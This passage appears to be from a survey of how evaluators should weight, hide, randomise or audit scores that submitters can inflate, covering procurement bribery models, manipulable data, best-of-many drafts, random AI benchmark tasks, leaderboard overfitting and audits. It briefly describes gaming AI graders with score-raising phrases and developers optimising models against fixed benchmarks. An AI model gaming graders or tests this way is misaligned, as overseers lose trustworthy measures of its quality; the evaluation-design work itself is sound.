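Economists have mostly studied inflated scores as a form of corruption. *Competitive procurement with corruption* (Burguet and Che, 2004) models a buyer who relies on an official to assess quality. Two firms that know each other's costs each offer a quality, a price and a bribe. The official can exaggerate one firm's quality by up to *m*, a limit that neither firm chooses. The official does this for the higher briber if it is enough to make that firm win, and only the winner pays its bribe.

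If *m* is at most Δ/3, where Δ is the efficient firm's lead in pseudo-value, the efficient firm still wins every time. But it must bid a lower price to beat a rival that has the official's help, so the threat of bribery benefits the buyer in the equilibrium that Burguet and Che consider most plausible.

If *m* is larger than Δ/3, the efficient firm wins with probability ½ + Δ/(6*m*). This probability is two-thirds when *m* = Δ and approaches one-half as *m* grows.

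It may seem strange that the efficient firm can't just pay the bigger bribe. The difficulty is that no single offer is safe against all others. Take three offers of equal quality:

- no bribe and a price of 1
- a bribe of 2*m*/3 and a price of 1 + 2*m*/3
- a bribe of 4*m*/3 and a price of 1 + 4*m*/3

The offer with the middle bribe beats the offer with none, and the offer with the largest bribe beats the middle one, because in each case the official's help outweighs the difference in price. But the offer with no bribe beats the one with the largest bribe, because their prices differ by more than *m*. By randomising over such offers, the weaker firm makes it very expensive for the efficient firm to guarantee a win, so the efficient firm prefers to charge more and accept some risk of losing. Once *m* exceeds about 1.24Δ, bribery softens price competition so much that even the efficient firm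 makes more money than it would under an honest official, which leaves only the buyer with a financial reason to complain.

Burguet and Che also derive the buyer's best response when the buyer can choose the weight on quality, *s*, in the rule S = *sq* − *p* and add a fixed bonus or penalty for either firm. The best weight is always below 1. This is because the official can change a score by at most *sm*, so lowering *s* reduces the official's power, and near *s* = 1 the loss from slightly worse quality is negligible.

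The buyer then sets the bonus or penalty so that the efficient firm's lead is exactly three times *sm*, just enough for it to win every time. This can mean favouring the efficient firm, whereas with an honest official the buyer would penalise it until its advantage disappeared.

### When the buyer should overstate quality

Huang and Xia (2019), in *Procurement auctions under quality manipulation corruption*, use a similar model but conclude instead that the buyer should sometimes give quality more weight than it is really worth. The official again adds *m* to one firm's quality, but the favoured firm is fixed in advance and, in their basic case, is always the less efficient one.

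In an example with the quadratic costs used above, the efficient firm has θ = 1, and the favoured firm has θ = 2 and receives a quality boost of 0.3. At the true weight of 1, the efficient firm can reach a score of 0.50 and the favoured firm 0.55, so the favoured firm wins and the buyer gains 0.20. If the weight rises to 1.2, both firms can reach a score of 0.72. Huang and Xia assume that ties go to the efficient firm, which then delivers quality 1.2 at a price of 0.72, and the buyer gains 0.48.

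The best linear rule would have given the buyer only 0.33 if the official had been honest. Favouritism towards the weaker firm benefits the buyer by putting pressure on the stronger one.

In this example, the buyer can do slightly better still, gaining 0.50, by requiring a minimum measured quality of 1.02 and accepting the lowest price. A scoring auction lets the favoured firm choose the quality that suits it best, whereas this standard forces it to deliver at least 0.72, which costs an inefficient firm more. The buyer can therefore keep the favoured firm from winning without demanding such excessive quality from the efficient one.

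The papers differ on whether firms compete in bribes, as they do in Burguet and Che, and on whether the buyer can give a particular firm a bonus or penalty. Judging from the same two firms, the second difference appears to be the important one, though the first is more conspicuous.

If Huang and Xia's buyer could give the efficient firm a bonus of 0.05, that firm would win at the true weight, and the buyer would gain 0.50 without distorting quality. Conversely, suppose Burguet and Che's buyer cannot treat the firms differently and *m* is 0.09. Their equilibrium formulas then give a best weight of 1.08 and a payoff of 0.30, while no lower weight yields more than 0.27. If the buyer can give individual bonuses, the best weight falls to 0.82 and the payoff rises to 0.34. So overstating quality substitutes for directly favouring the better firm.

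Huang and Xia rule out such bonuses because their buyer doesn't know which firm is efficient. Evaluators who use AI graders usually don't know which submitter is better either, since they grade to find out. This alone doesn't justify giving more weight to a manipulable score, because the argument for doing so also requires two other conditions.

The boost must usually go to the weaker submitter. If the efficient firm is likely to be the official's favourite, it profits from both its lower costs and the official's help, and raising the weight on quality increases both profits. Wang (2020), in *Quality manipulation and limit corruption in competitive procurement*, studies a model in which more efficient suppliers are willing to pay higher bribes, and the best rule in that model gives quality less weight.

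Overstating the weight on quality also helps only if the size of the boost doesn't depend on the weight. In the example, the favoured firm's advantage from a fixed boost grows in proportion to the weight, while the efficient firm's advantage from lower costs grows with the square of the weight, so the efficient firm wins if the weight is high enough. In the invented model above, firms respond to a higher weight by buying more inflation, so both advantages grow with the square and raising the weight doesn't change which firm wins. Overstating the weight therefore makes sense only if inflation has reached a ceiling, for instance because everyone who inflates already uses every available trick.

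Second-score auctions lead to higher bribes and are more vulnerable to corruption in Wang's model, although they were clearly better in Sano and Tsuruoka's model of accidental errors. A buyer choosing a format therefore has to decide whether corruption or accidental error is the bigger threat.

The papers' findings on competition also conflict. Wang finds that corruption becomes less likely as competition increases, whereas Huang and Xia point out that more competitors reduce the efficient firm's lead without reducing the official's power, which can help a favoured firm win.

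There is less evidence on how common such manipulation is. *An Empirical Study of Scoring Auctions and Quality Manipulation Corruption* (Huang, 2019) develops a test for exaggerated quality scores and applies it to Chinese auctions for computer server rooms. The bids generally fitted the competitive model better than the corruption model. This is mildly reassuring about one market, but officials can also help a firm by manipulating the scoring rule itself, which *Rigging the Scores* (Chen, 2025) examines.

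### Bribed officials and fooled graders

A bribed official and a fooled AI grader both raise measured quality above true quality without the buyer seeing the difference. In either case, putting less weight on measured quality reduces the return to manipulation, and a second check helps only if it is harder to manipulate. In Burguet's *Procurement Design with Corruption* (2014), contractors bribe the inspector after signing the contract, so an inspection at delivery does not remove the problem by itself. Running the same AI grader again on the finished work would have a similar weakness.

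The main difference is that the official in these models favours one firm at a time, while a trick that raises an AI grader's score can work for every submitter who knows it. This distorts the ranking mainly when some submitters don't know the trick or have scruples about using it. Also, a bribe transfers money from the firm to the official, whereas the time spent rewording a submission to raise its score is lost.

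Remedies that act on an official's motives don't carry over to AI graders either. The threat of dismissal or prosecution can deter an official, but it can't change how a language model responds to a phrase. Chen estimates that anonymous evaluation of calls for tender in China could eliminate suspicious rules and encourage more firms to take part, raising social welfare by 10%. Hiding the submitter's name from an AI grader removes any bias towards that name, but it doesn't stop a phrase in the submission from raising the score.

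The limit on manipulation may also be different for an AI grader than for an official. Burguet and Che give the example of a high-speed train contract, where an official could plausibly prefer the French design to the German one or the reverse, but couldn't rank a conventional train above both because that wouldn't look credible. An AI grader's errors aren't limited in this way, so the evaluator would have to measure how large they can get.

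The invented model with its inflation cost *k* is therefore closer to AI grading than the bribery models, at least while submitters are still discovering which tricks work. Once a trick is widely known, *k* is low for everyone, and the evaluator's best hope is that submitters use the trick equally.

### Paying on a fallible signal

*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction for choosing among language models in which payment depends directly on an imperfect evaluator. A buyer has a query worth *V* if it is answered correctly, and several companies offer models that could answer it. Each company reports its chance of success and its cost, and its score is *V* times the reported chance minus the reported cost. The company with the highest positive score wins, and its model answers the query. An automatic evaluator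 then accepts or rejects the answer. The company receives *V* minus the runner-up's score if the answer is accepted, and owes the runner-up's score if it is rejected.

In one of their simulations, *V* is 20. The best model succeeds 95% of the time at a cost of 13.8, for an expected surplus of 5.25, and the runner-up's expected surplus is 4.81. The winner receives 15.19 for an accepted answer and owes 4.81 for a rejected one. On average it earns 0.44 after costs, which is the difference between the two surpluses.

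The winner would not gain by exaggerating its chance of success, because its payment depends on the evaluator's verdict and the rival's score. As in any second-score auction, a company's report only determines whether it wins. If payment depended on the reported chance instead, every company would claim it was certain to succeed.

However, the companies are truthful about the chance that the evaluator will accept their answer, which may differ from the chance that the answer is correct. Suppose the evaluator accepted 93% of the runner-up's answers, although only 88% were correct. The runner-up's expected surplus, calculated from the acceptance rate, would then be 5.8, and it would win with a truthful bid even though the other model is the better choice.

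Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most 2*VL*(*M*₁ + *M*₂), where *M*₁ is the typical size of the evaluator's error, *M*₂ is the typical size of the companies' errors in predicting the evaluator, and *L* is the greatest rate at which the chance of success changes with a model's ability. In the standard logistic case, *L* is ¼, so with *V* = 20, *M*₁ = 0.5 and perfect prediction (*M*₂ = 0), the limit is 5, which is nearly the whole surplus in the simulation. The limit is therefore useful mainly when the evaluator is already quite accurate.

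The buyer can also lose money on average. Chen and colleagues rule this out when either the runner-up's expected score is high enough or the evaluator, on average, accepts the winner's answers no more often than they are correct.

They tested the design on recorded answers from 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It offered a better combination of cost and accuracy than five existing methods for choosing a model on all six sets of questions, although the difference was negligible on one set. It also lost the least value when they gradually replaced the correct marks on mathematics and coding tasks with an AI grader's marks.

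These tests cover only accidental errors. Small neural networks, rather than real companies, predicted each model's success, and the answers were recorded, so they couldn't adapt to the evaluator. The theory also treats a model's ability as given and the evaluator's error as independent of anything a company does.

The design also requires the buyer to fix the evaluator before bidding starts, so that the buyer can't change the standard afterwards to avoid paying. This protects honest companies, but it also lets every company optimize against an evaluator that won't change. A company that raises its acceptance rate by one percentage point gains *V*/100 on every query it wins, even if its answers are no more often correct. If persuading the evaluator is cheaper than improving the model, companies therefore profit more from persuasion.

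## How much weight to give a score that can be inflated

Journals, teachers and most research funders can't shift weight from quality to price, as the buyer in an auction can. They have to decide how much a grant or a mark should depend on a score that some submitters can inflate more easily than others. Suppose for now that their only aim is to match each decision to true quality.

### The best weight on a single score

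Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give each submitter two private traits, true quality η and gaming ability γ. The evaluator announces that its decision will be *b* times the score *x*, so a submitter gains *b* from every extra point. If *i* points of inflation cost the submitter *i*²/(2γ), it stops at *i* = *b*γ, and its score is

x = η + bγ

Gaming ability is therefore the inverse of the inflation cost *k* in the auction example. The decision misses true quality by

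bx − η = b²γ − (1 − b)η

In the simplest case, η and γ are independent, with mean zero and variance one. (A mean of zero for γ only means that the evaluator has already subtracted the average inflation.) The average squared error is then

(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from letting inflation affect the decision. The second term rises so steeply because a higher weight makes submitters inflate their scores more and also makes each point of inflation affect the decision more.

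An evaluator that ignores the score has an error of 1. Giving the score full weight, *b* = 1, would produce no error if nobody gamed it, but when submitters do, the error is also 1. An evaluator that calibrates its grader on old submissions and then gives the new scores full weight therefore does no better than one that gives everybody the same mark.

Suppose the evaluator notices the problem, collects new data and estimates how true quality relates to the score. If the current weight is *b*, the best-fitting coefficient is 1/(1 + *b*²). Starting from full weight, the evaluator would move to 0.5, then to 0.8 because submitters now inflate less, then to 0.61 and 0.73. The process settles at about 0.68, where the best-fitting coefficient equals the weight already in use. The error at that weight is 0.32.

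Frankel and Kartik show that a weight below 0.68 does better. The best weight is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29. A weight of 0.68 already fits the data, so lowering it slightly barely harms how the evaluator uses the scores, but it immediately makes the scores themselves more accurate.

### Why the evaluator is tempted to raise the weight

At a weight of 0.59, submitters inflate less and their scores are more trustworthy. Once the submissions are in, the best-fitting weight is 0.74, and switching to it would reduce the error from 0.29 to 0.26. But submitters who expect the switch will inflate as though the weight were 0.74 from the start, which raises the error to 0.37. Further adjustments lead back to 0.68. Only an evaluator that can keep to its announced rule gets the benefit of 0.59.

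The table shows how the result changes with the spread of gaming ability, which we still assume is unrelated to quality. Errors are in brackets.

| Spread of gaming ability, relative to quality | Full weight | Weight that fits its own data | Best committed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 1 (0.25) | 0.85 (0.15) | 0.77 (0.14) |
| Equal | 1 (1.00) | 0.68 (0.32) | 0.59 (0.29) |
| Twice as large | 1 (4.00) | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.46) |

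Most of the improvement over full weight comes from re-estimating the relationship after submitters have responded, which requires no commitment. Commitment removes another 8 or 9% of the error, so an evaluator that can't make binding promises loses only a modest gain in these cases.

The evaluator should worry more if weaker submitters are better at gaming the score. Frankel and Kartik think this is plausible for online sellers, since those who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. If quality and gaming ability have a correlation of −0.9, and gaming ability is half as spread out as quality, their formulas give a weight of 1.51 and an error of 0.52 without commitment, compared with a weight of 0.93 and an error of 0.25 with it. Inflation by the weaker sellers narrows the gaps between scores, so the evaluator puts more weight on the remaining differences. This increases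 the reward for inflating scores, which leads to more inflation.

The score stays more informative if better submitters are also better at gaming it. This may be true of test preparation, because well-resourced schools improve both students' knowledge and their test-taking skills. An evaluator may want to select partly for gaming ability, for example if the skill of presenting a project well also helps to run it. In the simplest case, the evaluator should go above the self-fitting weight, rather than below it, once gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what they are looking for.

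A single college that gives test scores less weight than the data justify will make worse admissions decisions than its rivals without noticeably changing how students prepare. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a market with many colleges to end up at the self-fitting weight. The same is presumably true of a small journal whose authors write for the whole field.

Fixed budgets create the other difficulty. A funder that supports the ten highest-scoring proposals can't lower the weight by multiplying every score by 0.59, since that changes neither the ranking nor what the winners receive. It has to make the money depend less on the score, for instance by awarding more, smaller grants or by deciding close cases on evidence that applicants can't inflate.

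### Several criteria and one combined score

Most rubrics have several criteria, and some are easier to inflate than others. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) extends the model to this case and separates the party that scores from the party that decides. An intermediary, such as the office that runs the AI grader, announces and commits to a weight for each criterion, then uses those weights to combine the criterion scores. The panel sees the combined score and decides as it likes, because it can't commit in advance to how it will decide.

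An example based on Ball's equations shows what the office can achieve. Applicants can't inflate criterion A, their record of past projects, but it measures true quality with some random error. Criterion B, the research plan, would measure true quality exactly if nobody gamed it. True quality, the ability to game B, and the error in A are independent, and each has variance one.

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error |
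|---|---|---|---|
| The panel sees both criterion scores | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.205 |
| The panel sees only the combined score | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.193 |
| The panel commits to a decision rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 |

The office gives the research plan less weight to discourage inflation. If it stopped there, the combined scores would understate the real differences between applicants. The panel would notice and scale the scores back up, which would restore the reward for inflating B. So the office also raises the weight on A until applicants who score one point above the mean are, on average, one point better. The panel then has no reason to rescale the scores.

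If the panel could see both criterion scores, it would want to put a weight of 0.18 on A and 0.65 on B, and applicants would anticipate that. With only the total, it can't tell how much came from each criterion, so it can't apply those weights. Hiding the separate scores therefore leads to better decisions in this example, and the combined score captures about 70% of what the panel would gain from full commitment.

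The benefit depends on the criteria being quite different. In Ball's running example, both criteria are equally accurate before gaming, and gaming ability is twice as spread out on one as on the other. Solving the equations for that case shows that the combined score reduces the error by less than 0.2%, which would hardly justify withholding anything from a panel. With only one criterion, linear weights give no benefit.

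When the criteria's errors are independent, a criterion's overweighting increases with the ratio σ_ε³/σ_δ, where σ_ε is the spread of its honest error and σ_δ is the spread in submitters' ability to game it. The criterion with the highest ratio gets the most weight relative to what the data would justify afterwards. Noisy criteria still get less absolute weight than accurate ones that are equally easy to game.

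A rubric designer should therefore consider how much submitters differ in their ability to inflate their scores on each criterion. A criterion that only a third of submitters know how to inflate can do more harm than one that everyone inflates by the same, larger amount. A field experiment in Kenya tested weights that account for these differences.

The weights in Ball's model are public, so even submitters can know them. The benefit comes from withholding the criterion scores from the panel. This requires that the panel not read the proposals and judge each criterion itself, as most funding panels do. The arrangement seems better suited to automated triage, where a programme officer receives one number per application and decides which applications go to reviewers.

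### The best of many drafts

In the earlier example, an applicant who could see the real grader's scores gained an average of 1.54 standard deviations by submitting the highest-scoring of ten equally good drafts. With a hundred drafts, she would gain 2.51. Whether this makes the score less informative depends on whether the evaluator knows how many drafts there were.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that the best of *k* noisy results is always more informative to an evaluator than a single random one if the noise is normally distributed and the evaluator knows *k*. The evaluator can subtract the average gain from picking the best result, which leaves only the variation in that gain between submitters. Because the normal distribution has thin tails, the best of ten draws varies less than a single draw, with a standard deviation of 0.59 compared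 with 1.

The table gives the correlation between score and true quality when quality and the grader's error both have a standard deviation of 1. Each submitter's drafts are equally good, and the number of drafts is unrelated to quality.

| Drafts per submitter | Correlation of score with true quality |
|---|---|
| Everyone writes 1 | 0.71 |
| Everyone writes 10 | 0.86 |
| Everyone writes 100 | 0.92 |
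| Half write 10, half write 100 | 0.82 |
| Half write 1, half write 10 | 0.66 |
| Half write 1, half write 100 | 0.56 |

In the last three rows, the evaluator doesn't know how many drafts each submitter wrote, so it can't subtract the right amount from each score. If two submitters are equally good but one writes ten times as many drafts, that submitter wins ten times out of eleven. The fourth row is still better than the first. The worst damage occurs when some people select among drafts and others don't, which is probably true of grant applicants now.

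In an earlier presentation, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) cover other kinds of noise and give a general test. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the noise in one draw. The best of *k* draws is more informative for every evaluator if −log(−log F) is convex, and less informative if it is concave. The function is convex for logistic noise, as it is for normal noise. For Gumbel noise it is a straight line, so selection makes no difference to an evaluator who knows *k*.

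Exponential noise, where most errors are small and the few large ones all raise the score, fails the test. If everyone submits the best of ten drafts, the correlation in the example above falls from 0.71 to 0.63, even though the evaluator knows about the drafts. An AI grader might have errors of this kind if it usually scores sensibly but badly overrates the occasional phrase, and searching through drafts is a good way to find such phrases. An evaluator could check for this by scoring many rewordings of the same text and looking for a few scores far above the rest.

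For some error distributions, whether selection helps the evaluator depends on how high the bar for acceptance is. When errors are uniform, with a hard limit in both directions, selection helps an evaluator with a high bar and hurts one with a low bar. The effects are reversed when errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has fat tails on both sides. With Laplace errors and a high bar, selection can hurt both parties, because the evaluator stops believing good results and rejects more of them.

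Uncertainty about *k* tends to hurt the evaluator whatever the noise distribution. It can even make a higher score weaker evidence of quality, since an extremely high score may reflect many drafts more than high quality. When the evaluator correctly anticipates *k*, submitters largely waste the effort they put into extra drafts. With Gumbel noise, submitters would be better off if the evaluator could observe how many drafts they had produced.

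An evaluator might do well to offer every applicant the same number of scored practice runs on the official grader. Applicants could still practise on other models, but this would narrow the gap between those with many drafts and those with one, and that gap matters more than the average number of drafts. The offer would backfire if the grader's errors looked like the exponential case.

Score inflation also depends on how an evaluator combines repeated attempts. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) compares two policies that American colleges use for students who take an admissions test more than once. One keeps the best complete attempt, and the other keeps the best score in each section, even from different days. With two attempts, two equally weighted sections, normal errors and no change in preparation, the second policy inflates scores by an average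 of 0.56 standard deviations of a section's error, compared with 0.40 for the first. Since wealthier students can afford more attempts, inflation also varies between students in ways that colleges can't fully observe. A journal that let authors resubmit and kept the best score on each criterion would have the same problem.

### When the decision is yes or no

Many evaluations end in acceptance or rejection, so the evaluator sets a pass mark rather than a weight. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) derive the best rule for this case when everyone faces the same known cost of falsifying a score. Their rule sets the official pass mark above the quality the evaluator requires and sometimes approves submitters who fall short.

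Suppose true quality is spread evenly from −3 to 2, the evaluator wants to approve everyone above 0, and inflating a score by one point costs a submitter exactly what approval is worth. If the pass mark is 0, everyone above −1 passes, because those between −1 and 0 inflate their scores. If the pass mark is 1, everyone above 0 passes and nobody below 0 tries, because reaching the mark would cost them more than approval is worth. The evaluator then makes no mistakes, but only because submitters between 0 and 1 inflate their scores. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification* and show that the best test requires it.

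If inflation takes less effort, with *c* = 0.4, even the highest possible pass mark of 2 is not enough. Everyone above −0.5 would inflate up to it, and 10% of all submitters would be wrongly approved. The best rule instead approves a score just below 0 with a probability of 20%, falling steadily to zero at −0.5. Inflating to the pass mark would then raise a submitter's chances by just enough to offset the effort, so submitters below 0 gain nothing from it. Wrongful approvals fall to 1% of all submitters.

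At *c* = 0.2, the evaluator also has to turn away some good submitters. It approves those above 0 only 80% of the time, because guaranteed approval for top scores would attract too many weak submitters. If inflation is free and the evaluator can't detect falsification, the test is uninformative, so the evaluator can only approve everyone or reject everyone.

Perez-Richet and Skreta's rule resembles Frankel and Kartik's advice to rely less on the score, even though it sets a stricter pass mark. Both reduce how much a single point can change the decision. With a sharp pass mark, one more point decides whether a submitter just below it is approved. Perez-Richet and Skreta's rule replaces that jump with a slope, along which each extra point raises the chance of approval by *c*, the cost of inflating the score by one point.

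The rule penalizes honest submitters, though. With *c* = 0.4, an honest submitter with a quality of 1 is approved only 60% of the time, while an equally good one who inflates always passes. A public funder could hardly defend a rule that works only if good applicants exaggerate. The rule also assumes that everyone has the same inflation cost. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024), a preliminary paper, presents a model in which the cost can also depend on private traits, such as gaming ability or discomfort with lying, and identifies conditions under which the evaluator can still base its decision on the submitted score alone.

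### Does a lower weight discourage good work?

All of these models treat the submitter's true quality as given. If a teacher makes an exam count for less, the grades may become more accurate, but the students may also learn less. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that their result could reverse if the evaluator also wants to encourage effort.

Their simplest case can be extended to show when this happens. Suppose a weight of *b* leads every submitter to improve its true quality by the same amount, and the evaluator values the improvement at *wb*, in the same units as the squared error. The evaluator now minimises

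(1 − b)² + b⁴ − wb

If *w* is zero, the best weight is still 0.59. It rises to 0.68, the weight the data justify, when *w* is 0.64, and for higher values the evaluator should commit to more than that. Full weight is best when *w* is 4, meaning the improvement is worth four times the entire loss from ignoring the score. So the objection is correct when submitters can improve a lot in response to the rule, but it rarely justifies giving an inflatable score full weight.

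Some evaluations can do little to encourage improvement. A funder that gives applicants a few weeks to write a proposal is mostly choosing among research teams whose abilities are already fixed. The objection is much stronger for coursework and for AI models in training, where the score exists to change what the submitter can do.

Even there, a higher weight helps only if submitters respond by improving. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) examines submitters who move up or down through a series of levels, each with its own threshold. In one simulation, no sequence of thresholds produced any improvement when gaming took less than 28% of the effort of honest improvement. Just above that point, some improvement became possible even though gaming was still much easier, presumably because an improvement lasts into later rounds and gaming has to be repeated. An evaluator therefore loses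 little by lowering the weight of a score that is very easy to inflate, because the higher weight mostly encouraged inflation.

With several criteria, the evaluator may not have to choose between accuracy and encouraging effort. In the example with a past record and a research plan, a one-point rise in true quality adds a point to both criteria, so the applicant's total reward is the sum of the two weights. Showing the panel only the combined score, instead of both scores, raises that sum from 0.79 to 0.81 and lowers the reward for inflating the plan from 0.59 to 0.52. Ball's equations imply that, when the criteria's errors are independent, the most accurate of the combined scores that are right on average is also the one that rewards true quality most. Full commitment by the panel is slightly more accurate but lowers the sum to 0.75.

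The number of attempts also affects effort. In Ling and colleagues' model, students prepare harder for their first test when a retake costs more, because they can rely less on a second chance. They prepare less when the college keeps the best score from each section, at least when the cost of effort is linear. A college could therefore encourage preparation by restricting retakes, without giving the test more weight. Higher fees would exclude the students who can least afford a second attempt, whereas a limit on attempts would apply to everyone.

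## Hidden tests, random tests and audits

The scoring rules discussed so far are public, so submitters can optimize against them precisely. An evaluator can make this harder by hiding part of the rule or drawing part of it at random. It can also publish the whole rule and audit some submissions afterwards.

### A test drawn at random

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of AI models. The submitter is a company developing a model, and the evaluator wants the model to do well on F, the set of all tasks that matter to society. The model's true quality is its average performance across F, weighted by each task's social relevance, which is roughly the task's share of real use. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks, and the developer may know others because AI companies build their own private tests.

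The evaluator first announces how it will choose test tasks and turn the results into a score. The developer then trains its model. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score only after training is finished.

If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, performance on other tasks doesn't affect the score. A developer with limited resources will neglect those other tasks, however important they are. This happens even if no test questions leak, since a developer can specialise in a type of task without seeing the questions.

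Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from those it knows, and the developer doesn't know which those are. The developer does best to maximise its expected score, given its beliefs about what might come up. Truong and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in true quality is at most

4B × (distance between the developer's beliefs and social relevance)

where B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences across tasks. If four tasks each have a relevance of 25% and the developer expects them with probabilities of 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%, the distance is 0.1 and the bound is 0.4B. The bound is loose, and a slightly more careful version of the proof halves it.

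Drawing test tasks at random from a pool helps because the developer believes the evaluator might test something that the evaluator has in fact never thought of. If the developer knew exactly which tasks were in the pool, a random draw would give it the same incentive as publishing the whole pool and averaging the results. The method therefore works best against a developer that knows more than the evaluator but assumes the evaluator knows just as much.

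### How a private test leaks

That belief is hard to sustain if the evaluator reveals the tasks after each round. Truong and colleagues consider a developer that knows every task in F, starts with correct beliefs and updates them after each draw. If the evaluator never changes its mix of tasks, the loss after *m* observed tasks is at most

4Bm / (m + |F|)

where |F| is the number of tasks in F. With 400 tasks, the bound is 0.10B after 10 observed tasks, 0.36B after 40 and 0.80B after 100. The loss can't exceed B, so the bound is uninformative from 134 tasks on. An evaluator that reveals ten tasks a month gets there in 14 months, while one that reveals a single task a month takes 11 years.

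But a score based on one task is very noisy. If a model's results have a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, its one-task score does too. Averaging over nine tasks drawn from a large pool cuts the standard deviation to 10 points, and averaging over 36 cuts it to 5, but the test then leaks 9 or 36 times as fast. Giving every model the same tasks makes comparisons somewhat more reliable, because a hard task lowers every model's score.

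The evaluator can also keep correcting its mix of tasks, for example by adding tasks where users report failures, so that what the developer has learned goes out of date. Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but it is only a rough guide. In two simulated settings it gave about 10 and 12 tasks, while the best numbers were 3 and 34. In the second setting, though, a wide range of numbers did nearly as well as the best.

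The simulations use MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. From the answers of 48 AI test takers to 13,542 questions, Truong and colleagues estimated eight underlying skills and built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of them, which drew on four of the skills, and the developer had to divide a fixed capacity among all eight. The developer ignored the other four skills however many tasks the evaluator published. With a random test, a developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the socially best model, while less well-informed developers gained less.

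In a repeated version with 200 rounds, the loss kept growing when the evaluator never corrected its mix, and it grew faster when each round revealed more tasks. When the evaluator did correct its mix, the loss rose at first and then fell. The simulated developer always responds optimally to its beliefs, so these results check the theory's arithmetic but don't show how real companies behave. Real evaluators may also be slow to correct their tests. HELM, a large collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

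Hiding the tasks doesn't help against a trick that works on all of them. If a certain phrase raises an AI grader's score on any submission, a submitter can use it without knowing what the test contains. Some attacks also succeed without any knowledge of the grader.

### Hiding the weights

An evaluator can also publish its criteria but conceal their weights. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a submitter who divides effort between two criteria and privately knows which is harder. Each unit of effort on the harder one is λ times as burdensome. The evaluator wants reasonably balanced work but doesn't know which criterion the submitter finds harder.

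If both criteria have the same published weight, the submitter puts all its effort into the easier one. Letting submitters choose among weightings doesn't solve this, because a weighting that gets one submitter to work on the criterion it finds hard is even more attractive to a submitter who finds that criterion easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear rules can get both types of submitter to work on both criteria.

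Suppose instead that a coin flipped after the work is done decides which criterion counts. A risk-averse submitter will then hedge. If both criteria receive some effort, the gap between the two effort levels is ln λ/(*r*β), where *r* measures risk aversion and β is the reward per point. The table uses λ = 1.2 and β = 1, with the published reward set to produce the same total effort cost.

| Rule | Effort on easier criterion | Effort on harder criterion |
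|---|---|---|
| Published equal weights | 0.45 | 0 |
| Coin flip, *r* = 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Coin flip, *r* = 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

If *r* is below 0.4, the submitter ignores the harder criterion even with the coin flip. Secrecy is also worse than a suitable published rule if the evaluator knows which criterion is harder or cares too little about balance. In those cases, the evaluator has to compensate the submitter for bearing risk and gets too little in return.

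Hidden weights work only if submitters are risk-averse, which limits their use for AI graders. Developers usually train a model to maximise its average reward, which makes it risk-neutral, so a coin flip between two weightings has the same effect on training as publishing their average. Hidden weights are better suited to a student taking one decisive exam, who is more likely to be risk-averse.

The comparison also covers only simple published weights. Ederer and colleagues note that a sufficiently complicated published formula could do better than the coin flip, though people might struggle to understand it. One fairly simple formula, counting only the lower of the two scores, would reward balance.

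### Limiting what each attempt reveals

Submitters can also learn about a hidden test from their own scores. In a machine-learning competition, participants predict hidden labels, such as which photos people liked, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's accuracy. A participant can submit 1,000 lists of random guesses, keep those that score above 50% and combine them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, the combined list should score about 61% on the leaderboard, although it does no better than guessing on new data.

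*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Small lucky gains then give the participant no information. In the version that Blum and Hardt tested, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the two submissions.

With *k* submissions and *n* labels, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). The Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which hardly changes as submissions accumulate. This is because the reported score can improve only a limited number of times, so a participant can't extract much information however often it submits.

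Blum and Hardt attacked an ordinary leaderboard and the Ladder with random guesses. The ordinary leaderboard's score quickly became misleading, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from chance. They then used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real photo-quality competition from 1,785 submissions, and only a few places in the top ten changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the second test shows only that the Ladder does little harm when overfitting isn't a problem.

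A participant can get around the limit by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Selective reporting on public leaderboards is a related problem.

The Ladder could make the practice runs suggested earlier for grant applicants safer, because an applicant would see a new score only after a clear improvement. But it protects only the estimate of quality as the AI grader measures it. If a rewording reliably raises the grader's score without improving the application, the Ladder will still report the higher score as a real improvement.

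### Audits and fines

An audit is a more expensive check that measures true quality more accurately than the original score does. For example, an expert might rerun an applicant's analysis. Economists have studied such checks since at least 1979, when Townsend analysed loans in which the lender must pay to verify the borrower's earnings (described in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, 2026).

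Suppose each point of inflation earns the submitter *a*, the evaluator audits each submission with probability *r*, and an audit always exposes inflation and leads to a fine of *f* per point. Inflating by one point then brings *a* − *rf* on average, so honesty is the best policy if

rf ≥ a

If inflation earns the submitter *a* = 0.5 and the evaluator audits 5% of submissions, the fine *f* must be at least 10, twenty times the gain. If an audit detects inflation only half the time, the fine must be at least 20.

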